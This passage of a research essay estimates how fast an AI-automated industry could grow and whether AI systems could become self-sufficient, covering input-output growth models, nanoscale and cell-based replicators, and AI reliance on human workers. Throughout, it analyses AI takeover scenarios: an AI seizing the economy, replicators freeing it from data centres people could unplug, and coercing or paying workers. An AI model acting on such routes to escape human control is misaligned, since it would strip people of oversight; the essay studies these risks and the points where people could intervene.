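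**Consumption.** The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Binder also calculates a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Competition could push reinvestment higher. For example, two equal countries might each be able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

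An industry growing this fast would mostly make machinery, metal and buildings for itself, so it could keep growing without customers. This answers the common objection that people want only so many cars and nobody would buy all the output. Construction and machinery together would account for 37% of the industry's output, compared with 6% in the United States today. The industry would still need an owner who wanted more factories, perhaps a government in an arms race or an AI system with goals of its own. If the owner were an AI system that did not care about people's consumption, the industry could also grow closer to the maximum rate.

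The results don't seem specific to the United States. Binder's rougher calculations for 18 rich countries give broadly similar rates. He found no reliable data for China, but he expects growth there could be somewhat faster because its industries use more labour and less machinery.

### Production methods for robots

American factories use methods that make sense when workers are expensive. Binder later estimated how fast the economy could grow if it replaced those methods with others that already exist. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

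He starts from a rate of 0.68 a year, using a separate delay for each industry. Several changes would raise it:

- **Removing what only people need.** An automated industry can do without offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88.
- **Running every plant well.** In a typical industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.
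- **Building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.** A machine that lasts 30 years does almost all its work after the economy has become enormously larger, so most of its durability is wasted.
- **Using more labour and less machinery.** Robot labour would cost roughly 8% of a human wage, so it would often be better to add robots than to buy labour-saving equipment.

Together these give about 1.3 a year. Binder also considers older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. When he lets the economy make each of 97 comparable goods by the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and adds most of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7–1.8.

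Some of these improvements are more believable than others. An industry without people clearly doesn't need offices. The upper estimates of how much cheaper equipment could become are much weaker, because an AI model supplied them without any supporting measurements. Going back to older methods would also mean redesigning much of industry, and a calculation of steady growth leaves out the time that would take.

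Delays also hold back an industry more the faster it grows. An industry that would double every four months with no delay before new equipment starts work would take more than seven months with a six-month delay. With that delay, making its equipment twice as productive would raise its growth rate by only about half.

### Forethought's two rougher estimates

Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025 with much less data. One of its methods estimates how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures as billions, but the ratio is the same.) This suggests a doubling time of about two years, and Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut it to a year or less.

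The two-year figure doesn't account for new factories helping to build further factories. With continuous reinvestment, the same ratio gives about 17 months. Both figures leave out wear and cover only manufacturing. An automated industry would also have to expand its mines and power stations, as Binder's calculation requires.

Forethought's other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself:

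1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot might do six times as much work, because it runs day and night and an AI directs it well. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months.
4. Its price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and the factory cost per robot could be ten times higher. This lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years.
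5. Part of a robot's price pays for human office work, which AI would do almost for free. This brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

Forethought is right to put less weight on this method, because several of its steps are guesses that happen to cancel out. Forethought also expects initial doubling times of about a year in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another. The agreement with Binder is therefore weak support for his figure, especially since Forethought credits him with suggesting the factory method.

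Forethought also expects growth to speed up with experience. In the economy as a whole, the cost of a product has tended to halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed this pattern and started with a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The robot population would grow 512-fold in a little over five years instead of nine. This acceleration can't continue indefinitely, and it might not happen at all if the cost of factories or chips fell more slowly than the cost of robots. Doubling in days would probably need very small machines.

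### From today's economy to the first doubling

Today's economy lacks the mix of industries that these growth rates assume. It has very few robots, and it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery.

A simple model shows how long the change might take. Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and stays the same size. It invests a share *s* of its output in a new automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The capital K of the automated industry then grows by:

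dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, after *t* years it reaches:

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If the automated industry needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy when K = vY. Total output has then doubled. Solving for the time gives:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The United States puts about 13% of its output into physical capital. If all of that went into the automated industry, with *g* at 0.6 and *v* at 1.5, the first doubling would take about three and a half years. Binder gets about five years because he uses the higher ratio of capital to output in today's economy. His estimate seems slightly too long, since an industry that adds 60% to its capital each year must produce at least 60 cents a year for every dollar of capital.

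The amount invested matters less than one might expect. Even if the economy invested only 0.1% of its output, the first doubling would come after about 11 years, because the automated industry would soon supply most of its own investment.

In the model, an automated industry could also be growing very quickly while the whole economy still looked fairly normal. In the 13% example, the automated industry produces about 12% as much as the old economy after one year and 34% after two. It nearly triples in the second year, much faster than it could on its own, because the old economy is still supplying it with machinery and materials.

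This model is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats any output as a potential machine tool. In the two-industry example, suppose the $125 of machinery is badly allocated at the start, with only $10 in the machinery industry. That industry can make $20 of new machinery in a year, but $11.50 of that is needed to replace what wears out elsewhere. If the owners let surplus equipment wear out and put all $20 into making more machinery, the machinery industry nearly triples in a year. Total output could stay flat or even fall in the meantime.

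Binder simulates this change for 71 industries, with a planner who invests as well as possible without reducing what people consume. Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy supply is much slower, because it is already a large part of the economy and expanding it takes a great deal of equipment. These are his estimates of how many years energy supply would take to double:

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
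|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

He expects the first doubling to take four to five years in the most plausible cases. The second is faster, taking another 2.3 years with 50% investment and a half-year delay.

Stripping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because most surplus buildings are homes, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for building factories. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. So even an AI system that seized the whole economy and was willing to make people much poorer would probably need several years for the first doubling.

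### Tasks that resist automation

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assesses nine of the many objections economists have raised to forecasts of explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. For physical production, the most important objection is probably that machines might learn to do almost, but not quite, everything.

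Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the remaining human tasks as "weak links". In their model, an economy needs every task, and a large amount of one can only partly make up for a lack of another. How far it can do so depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they set below 1. If it is 0.5 and there are 20 equally important tasks, total output is:

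Y = 20 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₂₀)

If each of 20 tasks starts at 1, total output is 1. If machines do ten times as much of 19 tasks and the last stays at 1, total output rises only to 6.9. Even if machines did an infinite amount of those 19 tasks, total output could not exceed 20.

Jones and Tonetti also fit a fuller model to American history. In this model, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates deserve little confidence because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over in each year, a step they call "heroic". The underlying logic is much stronger because it assumes only that tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

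Binder replies that workers can switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to it. With 20 times as many people doing that task, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and by then AI systems might have learned the remaining task.

This is a good answer for an economy in which people and machines work together, though it assumes that an office worker in Ohio can retrain as a mine electrician in Chile. It doesn't apply to an AI industry that has lost its human workers. If nobody does the twentieth task, total output falls to zero once any stocks of what that task produces run out. The same 5% of work that might barely slow an industry with human workers might therefore stop this one completely.

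Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less than a reader might infer from their numbers. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation* model, growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that still hold back output. Binder's calculation starts at that point. He also measures physical output, so his result doesn't depend on whether machines can replace babysitters or singers. The three mainly disagree about how soon machines could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing.

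### Dollar figures and missing suppliers

Input-output tables record dollars, while factories need particular objects. However, a change in prices alone does not affect the calculated growth rate. If the price of machinery doubled in the two-industry example, each dollar of machinery would take $0.20 of materials instead of $0.40, and each dollar of materials would need $3.00 of machinery instead of $1.50. The growth rate would still be 0.7.

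The main problem is that a single line of a table can cover many different products, so the calculation can't show when one of them, such as EUV machines, has only one supplier. If an industry couldn't do without some component, it would eventually grow no faster than the output of that component, however cheap the component was.

Binder's growth estimates have so far been higher with more detailed tables. With free labour and current operating hours, the maximum rate for the United States is 0.54 a year with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. Broad categories combine unneeded, slow-growing products with the rest, while detailed tables let the model exclude them. But even a table with 398 industries is far too coarse to show a single supplier of lithography machines separately.

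The equipment data is also less detailed than a reader might expect from the number 398. *The AI Industrial Explosion* takes capital per dollar of output from tables with only about 70 industries. It therefore assigns chip factories the average for the wider group of electronics makers, which is probably a large underestimate. Correcting this would matter mainly in an economy that needed far more chips than Binder assumes.

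### Slow adoption

Businesses often take decades to adopt a new technology, and governments could ban robots or limit their numbers. Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that bans would be hard to maintain because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. He also thinks a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

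That may be true for someone forecasting the economy of 2100, but a few years could matter a great deal to people trying to keep control of AI. By Binder's estimate, a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would produce four times as much as its rival. His argument about bans also depends on political choices that input-output tables can't predict. Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with him commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right. The calculations give an upper limit on growth, and how close an economy came to it would depend on who controlled the machines and what they wanted.

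### A small industry without trade

Binder says his maximum growth rate applies to any economy that uses the same production processes, including one built from scratch. This is true only if the new economy has all the processes, in the right proportions. A small group of machines cut off from trade would probably lack many of them.

For von Neumann's model, QuantEcon defines a set of goods as independent if an economy can make all of them without using any goods from outside the set, which is much the same as closure. Calculating the growth rate of the whole American economy doesn't identify the smallest independent set within it. Broad categories also make such a set look easier to assemble than it is, because a group of machines with one pump factory would appear to have a machinery industry.

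The American figures also depend on trade. Binder's model has no imports or exports, so it treats imported machinery as if American factories had made it by their usual methods. A real industry that lost access to foreign suppliers would have to build the missing factories first.

The equations also leave out the minimum size of factories. In them, an industry a thousandth as large needs only a thousandth of each factory, but nobody can build a thousandth of a chip fab. If fabs made up 1% of an industry's capital, an industry with a single $10 billion fab would have $1 trillion of capital, or about 3% of the $34 trillion in Binder's model. A smaller industry could still own a fab, but would have to put a much larger share of its output into building one. With $10 billion of capital and a growth rate of 0.7 a year, it would have to stop growing for about 17 months and put all its net output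 into the fab, even if it already had the know-how to make every part. Simpler chips and smaller plants would reduce this burden.

A small industry would also be more fragile. If one smelter fails in a national economy, manufacturers can buy metal from another, but an isolated industry with only one smelter would have to rely on its metal stocks until it repaired the smelter. Such interruptions are hard to see in a large economy's average growth rate because they rarely happen everywhere at once.

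## Microscopic and biological replicators

A small isolated industry struggles partly because nobody can build a working chip fab at a thousandth of the usual scale. Some accounts of AI takeover avoid this problem by replacing factories with microscopic replicators. Eliezer Yudkowsky has imagined an AI that designs "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists what would attract an AI to this route: the machines could spread unnoticed, multiply within days and do without human workers. The AI might also move onto computers made in the same way, so it would no longer depend on data centres that people can bomb or unplug.

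Microscopic organisms can copy themselves quickly, but it is much less certain whether tiny machines could also replace mines, power stations and chip factories.

### Why small things copy faster

A robot arm a thousandth as long as another finishes each movement in a thousandth of the time if their tips move at the same speed. It can therefore assemble its own mass of parts a thousand times sooner. Smaller objects also have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can absorb materials faster relative to their weight.

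Freitas and Merkle compared copying time with mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of which exist only on paper. The trend is roughly:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. Something 10,000 times lighter copies itself about ten times faster. The formula gives about 50 minutes for a typical bacterium and about seven months for a one-kilogram animal. It gives ten years for the NASA team's 100-ton lunar factory, which the designers planned to copy itself in one year, so the formula is only a rough guide to machines.

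Living cells also show that full closure is possible at this scale. Some bacteria make all their working parts, including the parts that make parts, from simple chemicals. Self-sufficient cells can be far smaller than a speck of dust. Freitas and Merkle note that bacteria 300 to 500 nanometres across are common in nutrient-poor environments, while smaller cells are not.

### Doubling times borrowed from biology

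Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become:

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Forethought's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours | Perhaps too simple to go on to build complex machines |
| Fruit flies | Days | They have brains but are weak and fairly limited |
| Rats | About six weeks | None; this is the cautious comparison |

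Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable lower limit on what robot doubling times could be. The comparison with rats proves that something with senses, muscles and a brain can double in weeks. It is much weaker evidence about industry, because rats eat food that other organisms have already made and so need, in Zuse's terms, an elaborate frame.

Algae are a fairer comparison, since they live on light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and the fastest double their numbers every couple of hours. But they can't supply electricity, build large rigid structures or carry power across a country. Only humans have built chips and power lines, and the human population takes decades to double.

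Forethought suggests that tiny replicators could multiply first and then switch to building larger machines, either by something like instinct or on instructions from an AI. The replicators' doubling time would then not be the doubling time of the whole industry. If they doubled every day but took a year to build a working chip plant, the supply of chips would still grow slowly. A long power line would also need as much metal as before.

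Another of Forethought's calculations extrapolates from how costs have fallen in other industries. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, while 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion. If costs kept falling until that many had been made, the doubling time would shrink to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. A doubling time of less than a second suggests that the method breaks down long before then.

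### The case for molecular manufacturing

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random. Since the 1980s Eric Drexler has argued that tiny machines could instead press reactive molecules together at chosen points, so that each bond forms where the design requires. A "nanofactory" containing huge numbers of such machines could make many products, including another nanofactory.

The most striking number concerns a robot arm that Drexler designed, with about 50 parts and 4 million atoms. It is meant to place a million atoms a second, so Freitas and Merkle calculate that it could assemble its own mass in about four seconds. This leaves out nearly everything else a replicator needs, and the estimates rise steeply as designers include more. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gives the second and third figures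 below:

| What the estimate covers | Copying time |
|---|---|
| One arm, with everything supplied to it | 4 seconds |
| Two arms and a simple computer, at least 70 million atoms | About 100 seconds |
| Drexler's complete manufacturing system | About 1,000 seconds |
| An assembler designed by Merkle and Freitas | About seven weeks or more |

The last figure follows from Freitas and Merkle's remark that their assembler would need to copy itself at least 1,000 times faster to match living things. They also put its energy use at roughly 4 to 15 gigajoules per kilogram, or 50 to 200 times what making aluminium takes today. Even so, machines that doubled every seven weeks would multiply more than a hundredfold in a year.

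All these figures assume that someone can build the first arm, supply it with molecules and power, and correct its mistakes, but no such arm exists. Other machinery would have to deliver a million molecules a second, each facing the right way and ready to react. Freitas says that designs for nanomachines typically need about 1,000 times as much power for their volume as living things use, and all of that power becomes heat. To have an even chance of copying its 4 million atoms perfectly, an arm would have to misplace fewer than about one atom in 6 million. Otherwise something would have to find and repair the errors.

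A nanofactory would not have to survive in the wild. Freitas and Merkle report that the "autoproductive" systems Drexler described in 2004 deliberately lack closure, for safety. A system with closure would be more useful to an AI acting against people, but it is harder to design.

### Objections from chemistry

The chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known critic, thought that the tools would have to control too many atoms at once (the "fat fingers" problem) and couldn't let go of a reactive fragment once they held it (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler replied that his machines would position whole molecular groups, whose shape and motion would determine which bonds formed and broke.

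A 2023 blog post, *grey goo is unlikely*, extends Smalley's argument that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". Its main objections are:

- At ordinary temperatures molecules shake violently, so a rigid arm can't reliably put a flexible, enzyme-like tool in the right place.
- Without liquid inside the machine, its parts would clump together. A vacuum would leak whenever materials passed in or out.
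- Building diamond takes ingredients so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme, and a machine in a diamond shell would have no way to open it in order to copy itself.
- The machine would still need enzymes to make its fuel and ingredients. It would therefore contain most of a living cell, and its arms would be useful only for making more arms.

Commenters on the post pointed out that the tools in computer simulations of diamond-building don't resemble enzymes. They also suggested that electricity or mechanical motion could carry energy into a vacuum more easily than chemicals could, and that living cells might do the growing while dry machinery made what cells can't make.

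These objections seem strong against the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which would have to compete with bacteria in open air and water. They are weaker against machinery in a cold, sealed vacuum chamber. But a chamber needs pumps, refrigerators and a power supply, so it would still depend on much of the industry that tiny replicators were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Atom-by-atom assembly in 2026

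Until recently, this debate involved very few experiments. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to see working commercial nanofactories by 2030. Freitas and Merkle helped lead it from the early 2000s. Only one experimental team joined, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few poor images and switched to silicon. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, judged the research "fairly dead".

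It has since revived at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced the company's method, which moves a flat piece of silicon over upright molecules instead of the usual sharp tip over a surface. Each molecule can image the silicon and react with it, so researchers can choose a site, change it and check the result.

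*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) reports using this method to add carbon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) reports redesigning the tool to remove silicon. The first result in the table comes from *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter.

| Operation | Successful attempts |
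|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms at a prepared site | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 |

Cowie and colleagues also placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. Blue and colleagues had much less control on bare silicon. The original tool left its carbon there only 54% of the time and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead. Replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortening its legs made every removal attempt succeed. The team then removed about ten atoms in sequence and showed that the tool could pick up a stray atom left by an earlier step.

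*Mechanosynthesis* argues that these results show Smalley's "fingers" objection to be a design problem, not a law of nature. The newsletter is sympathetic to the field, and Freitas and Merkle are among the experimenters, but the counts support that conclusion for these particular reactions.

This work is still very far from producing a replicator. It takes place in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, or 77 for the silicon-removing tool. Each carbon-placing molecule delivers one pair of atoms and is then used up, and chemists have to make the molecules by ordinary chemistry. Even at one pair a minute, placing 4 million atoms would take nearly four years. With a 93% success rate, the chance of 100 correct placements in a row is below one in 1,000, so building any larger structure would require finding and fixing mistakes. The longest carbon chain so far has four atoms, and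 the equipment hasn't made any part of itself.

### DNA machines and robots built from cells

Other engineers start with biological materials. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, lists new rules for folding DNA into shapes faster and with fewer failures, and a computational framework for designing DNA structures about a micrometre across. These advances would help people make DNA structures, but they are not a step towards structures that copy themselves unaided.

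Robots made of living cells have come closer to copying themselves. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues reported that moving clusters of frog cells could sweep loose frog cells into piles, some of which became new moving clusters. Like von Neumann's machine in its stockroom, the clusters assembled copies from ready-made parts. The researchers supplied the loose cells, however, so the clusters did not do the difficult work of making the parts. The process died out after a few generations.

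### Heat, materials and distance

Freitas also asked how fast tiny replicators could turn all living matter on Earth into copies of themselves. He considered several limits:

- **Distance.** Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. This is a weak limit, because they could start from many places at once.
- **Materials.** Existing designs contain far more sulphur than living things do. Collecting enough could make copying take up to 41 times as long, much as scarce copper would slow a lunar factory.
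- **Energy.** Airborne replicators a micrometre across that lived on sunlight would need nearly three hours per copy.

The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. The last doubling releases the most, and the Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer. The shortest time for that doubling is therefore:

time = heat released / (heat the Earth radiates when warmer − heat from the Sun)

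If warming were limited to about 4°C, the last doubling would take 19 months. It would take about four months if the average temperature could rise to 27°C, and 12 days if it could reach the boiling point of water. Freitas gives 20 months for the whole process with 4°C of warming, but his rule implies that the earlier doublings slowed by heat would together take about as long as the last one. The much less efficient assembler he designed with Merkle would need at least 60 years for the last doubling alone.

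Freitas concludes that people could detect such replicators early enough to respond. This seems right for replicators built to consume everything, but Peter McCluskey objected that replicators would not need to convert so much living matter quickly. An AI that only wanted to replace its industry would need far less. Fifty million tons of replicators that doubled once a day would release heat equal to about 0.03% of what the Earth receives from the Sun. The heat limit rules out converting the whole living world very quickly, but not an industry of that size.

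### Could AI take this route first?

In their discussion, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon such machines could exist. Cotra thinks they could plausibly make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do. She suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, self-replicating, "semi-biological" machines, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find some way, but that it might take a new kind of technology and decades of development.

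They differ mainly over how far intelligence can replace experiments. The history of atom-by-atom assembly partly supports both sides. Practical problems that nobody could have solved by calculation alone, such as repairing a damaged microscope tip, held up Moriarty's team. CBN's researchers later made progress by arranging the equipment more cleverly and changing one atom in a molecule, ideas that a superintelligent system might find sooner. Few people worked on the problem in between, so the time that passed makes it look harder than it was.

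Lee's estimate of decades seems reasonable for research at human speed. A much more capable AI could choose better experiments and run many at once, so it might need far less time, but it would still have to go from four-carbon chains to a complete working machine. No existing result shows how many rounds of experiments that would take, so a confident forecast in either direction is hard to justify.

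An AI that succeeded in building these replicators might still depend on existing industry. It would need laboratories, chemicals and electricity until the first replicators worked, and it would still need hardware to run on afterward. Semi-biological machines that multiplied every day would not help much if they couldn't make computers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* assumes that an AI could not move onto biological hardware. If so, chips would remain vitamin parts, and the AI would still have its most difficult supply problem even after bypassing mines and factories.

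## Relying on human workers, and the chances to intervene

AI systems that can't make their own chips could get people to make them. Fabs, mines and power stations already have staff, so AI systems that could direct, pay, persuade or coerce those people could use existing industry without building robots. But they would be relying on people who might refuse. How much protection this gives depends on how many workers the AI systems need and whether people see a reason to refuse in time.

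### AI systems that hire people

AI systems already pay people for physical work on a very small scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists jobs such as checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

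Most of the customers seem to be human, though. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman. The site labelled 676 as coming from people and 72 as coming from agents or bots, though its labels aren't always reliable. About half of the tasks involved physical action. The registration figure suggests that many people are willing to take such work, but there is little sign yet of much demand from AI systems. According to JURIST, there is also usually a company or developer behind the agent.

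Managing staff is harder than paying people to run errands. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has an agent called Luna running a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, according to Fortune (2026). *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone for the first time in August. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people then reviewed the decision. The shop lost almost $40,000 in five months, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026).

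This is a poor record, but Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had released stronger models by the time of the dismissal. The workers' behaviour may be more informative than Luna's. They took ordinary jobs at ordinary pay under an AI manager, and nobody had to deceive or threaten them.

### How much more people could produce

Forethought expects AI direction of human workers to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it requires better AI but not better robots. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI systems would watch the work and advise each person as they did it, use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

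| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |
| **All three** | **12 times, rounded to about 10** | |

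The factors multiply because each applies to the result of the others. If there are twice as many workers and each produces twice as much, total output is four times as high. If better management triples that output, the total is twelve times as high.

That estimate is correct only if the factors are independent and nothing else runs short, and neither seems likely. Top firms are probably more productive partly because they employ better workers, so the estimate counts some of the gain twice. They may also have better machines. Binder puts the output of a plant near the top of its industry at 1.5 times that of an average plant with the same inputs. Replacing Forethought's factor of 3 with 1.5 gives a sixfold increase.

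Machines and materials are a bigger problem. Even a perfectly directed crew can't get twice as much steel out of a furnace that is already full, and ten times the output would take roughly ten times the ore. Extra workers could raise output a good deal by running existing plants at night. But until new machines arrived, a twofold or threefold increase seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. Forethought says it is uncertain about all these numbers.

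Companies have barely started on any of this. Nissan uses AI cameras to watch how its American factory workers bend and walk (Carscoops, 2026, *Nissan's AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*). In a Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large manufacturers, 29% reported using AI across a whole facility or network (cited in Holmes, 2026, *AI manufacturing must start with workers*). At Amazon, a new AI scheduling system reportedly did not work as hoped and caused trouble with managers (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, relaying another report).

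Any gain from directing workers better would be a one-off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The gain could still increase the demand for workers for a while. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers once AI can do all office work, and thinks factories might employ more people while the investment boom lasts.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

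Cotra and Lee discuss how few people an AI industry might eventually need. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work and people doing the remaining odd jobs. The people wouldn't need special skills, because AI systems would watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces. She finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough.

Lee agrees that AI could run a society this way long before robots can do everything, if the people put up with it. But he expects this to take tens of millions of people, and later says he isn't sure whether the number is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra also guesses tens of millions for today, so the two disagree mainly about how far the number can fall.

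Lee's main reason is that the leftover jobs are scattered around the world, as in his example of the mine in Chile. Suppose 30 million people do the work now and machines take over 99.99% of it, leaving enough work for 3,000 people. If the industry has 20,000 mines, plants and stretches of cable that each need someone on hand at all hours, it would still need about 100,000 people, because covering every hour of the week takes about five people per site, even if they spend most of their time waiting.

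If the repairs could wait two days, a few thousand people travelling between sites might be enough. So the dispute depends heavily on how urgent the remaining jobs are and whether an unskilled person with good instructions can do them.

Growth would push the number of human workers back up. An industry that automated 99% of its work and then grew a hundredfold would need as many people as before. Lee expects companies to do something like this, automating 95–99% of a job, hiring a person for the rest and then expanding production.

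He also argues that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanlike bodies, they could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. An industry that needed only a few thousand people might therefore soon need none. This seems right for simple jobs, but not for jobs that even a new robot can't do.

The two may also have different industries in mind. Lee discusses everything a modern civilisation makes, while Cotra discusses only what is needed to sustain a population of AI systems. Those systems would need clothes and hospitals only for their human workers, which suggests a lower number than Lee's. However, chips alone depend on thousands of upstream products, so the reduction may be smaller than it looks.

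Nobody has counted how many human workers AI production depends on. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, including how automated TSMC and the power stations are, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. To settle the dispute, the map would also have to record how many sites there are, how often and how quickly a person has to step in at each, and how much training the job takes. Strikes and epidemics could provide some of this evidence, because they show how long a plant can run with hardly anyone in it.

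Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, which he calls a "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any machine that took over a human task. Her measure seems better for tracking how far the number of human workers needed has fallen, and Lee's for judging whether it could reach zero.

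### What the number means for people's leverage

Cotra thinks takeover scenarios depend heavily on whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

Paying 5,000 workers $100,000 a year would cost $500 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Paying 30 million workers $50,000 a year would cost $1.5 trillion. Those workers would also need food, housing, schools and some kind of government, so AI systems that relied on them would have to keep much of human society going.

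A larger workforce doesn't necessarily give people more control. With millions of workers, more of them could notice that something is wrong, but each is easier to replace, and a refusal works only if very many of them agree on it and are willing to lose their pay. A few hundred engineers who maintain the machines in chip factories could do more damage by leaving than a million labourers, but they would also be much cheaper to win over.

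Existential Risk Observatory raises a more basic objection: an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry. It could let people keep working for as long as it needed them, and have them build their own replacements. If so, its dependence on workers would keep people alive for a time without giving them back control. This argument seems strong once people can no longer organise a refusal to work, but weak before then.

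### Points at which to refuse

Before control is lost, slow construction gives people time to intervene. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build and a cutting-edge chip fab two to four, and both rely on parts that few companies make. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a conventional robot industry being built and attack it before it was finished.

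According to The Sociable, a RAND Corporation study concluded that AI would need four things to threaten human extinction: the aim of causing it, access to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. An AI's aims are hard to observe, but outsiders can see and count the factories, power stations and robots it would need to survive without maintainers. Cotra likewise suggests in Planned Obsolescence that an AI system attempting a takeover soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency that people could watch for.

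People could act on what they saw without using force or knowing an AI system's goals. A utility can decline to connect a site to the grid, a government can withhold a building permit or an export licence, and a supplier can turn down an order.

### Factories built in the open

All this depends on people seeing the factories as a threat. If companies built them for profit and governments built them for defence, the factories would not be secret, and their owners would probably announce each opening. In AI 2027, governments create the special economic zones themselves.

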